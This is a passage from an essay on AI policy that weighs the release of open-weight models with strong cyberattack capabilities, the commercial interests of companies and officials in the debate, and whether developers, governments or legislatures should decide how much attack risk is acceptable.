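The portfolio approach points to a delay like Z.ai's, but longer. Z.ai waited about two weeks, roughly a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open model with similar skills. Defenders found thousands of flaws in those months, so the cybersecurity writer Uren (2026) goes too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* by treating the speed of open models as a sign that restriction had stopped mattering. But Z.ai had little incentive to wait longer alone, because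 Moonshot or another rival could have published first and taken its users.

### Who stood to gain

Nearly everyone in these disputes had a commercial interest in the position they took. Anthropic sells closed models, was preparing to sell shares, and loses business when people can download a model nearly as good. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, though OpenAI publishes an open one too. Axios reported that both companies signed the letter after initially abstaining. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Moonshot and Z.ai can use free weights to win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China.

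The smaller participants and the US government weren't neutral either. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and Gladstein says Nvidia has acquired it. Lambert's newsletter is among the letter's signatories. Gladstein promotes the kind of AI training that his own programme provides. Export controls gave US officials influence over releases, and Sacks speaks for an administration that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones.

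Statements against interest are therefore more informative than the rest, though none of this shows that anyone was wrong. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models even though he admits it would shield his company from competition. Anthropic's researchers accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The signatories, many of whom profit from open weights, concede that nobody can take back weights once they are released. These concessions show a good deal of agreement, and the main open question is whether attackers or defenders gain more.

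### Who may set the exchange rate?

Even if that question had an answer, somebody would have to decide how much extra damage from attacks is worth accepting to keep power dispersed. Anthropic made that decision in April, the Commerce Department in June, and Z.ai in August, all without asking the people who would live with the result.

The case for leaving the decision to the developer is that it knows the model best, can act fastest, and is normally free not to sell something. In the dispute over the hidden limits, Konwinski criticizes Anthropic less for deciding badly than for having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". A company's freedom not to sell is a weak argument here because most of the people affected aren't its customers. For example, someone whose hospital closes after a cyberattack never agreed to Z.ai's terms of use.

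Elected governments have a better claim, since voters can remove them. But the officials who issued the June order gave no details, and issuing it gave them influence over future releases. A sensible minimum is that nobody should judge how dangerous their own power would be. Anthropic therefore shouldn't judge how dangerous its lead is, and the executive branch shouldn't judge how dangerous its control over AI companies is. For the same reason, companies that make money from open weights shouldn't decide how many attacks are acceptable.

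One way to meet this standard is to separate facts from values. Testing institutes can report what a model does, as the British and American institutes did for Kimi K3, and a legislature can decide in advance how much risk of each kind to accept. Transport ministries do something similar when they set a value for preventing a road death years before they plan a particular junction. Deciding in advance also answers the complaint that legislatures are too slow to rule on models that arrive every few weeks.

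Companies will still try to shape the law. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of an AI safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. But they are arguing in public over a text that legislators can amend, which was not true of the hidden limits or the order of 12 June.

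A national legislature, however, has no authority over other countries. Moonshot's decision to publish affected Americans, and the Commerce Department's order affected customers in every country where Anthropic sold Fable 5. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, which means the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He believes limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Cooperation to prevent deaths seems plausible, but an agreement to protect freedom is very hard to imagine, because no authoritarian government would sign one that counted its own rule as a harm. An international standard would therefore probably limit misuse and leave out power concentration. The activists Gladstein describes would have no vote in choosing the governments that wrote it.
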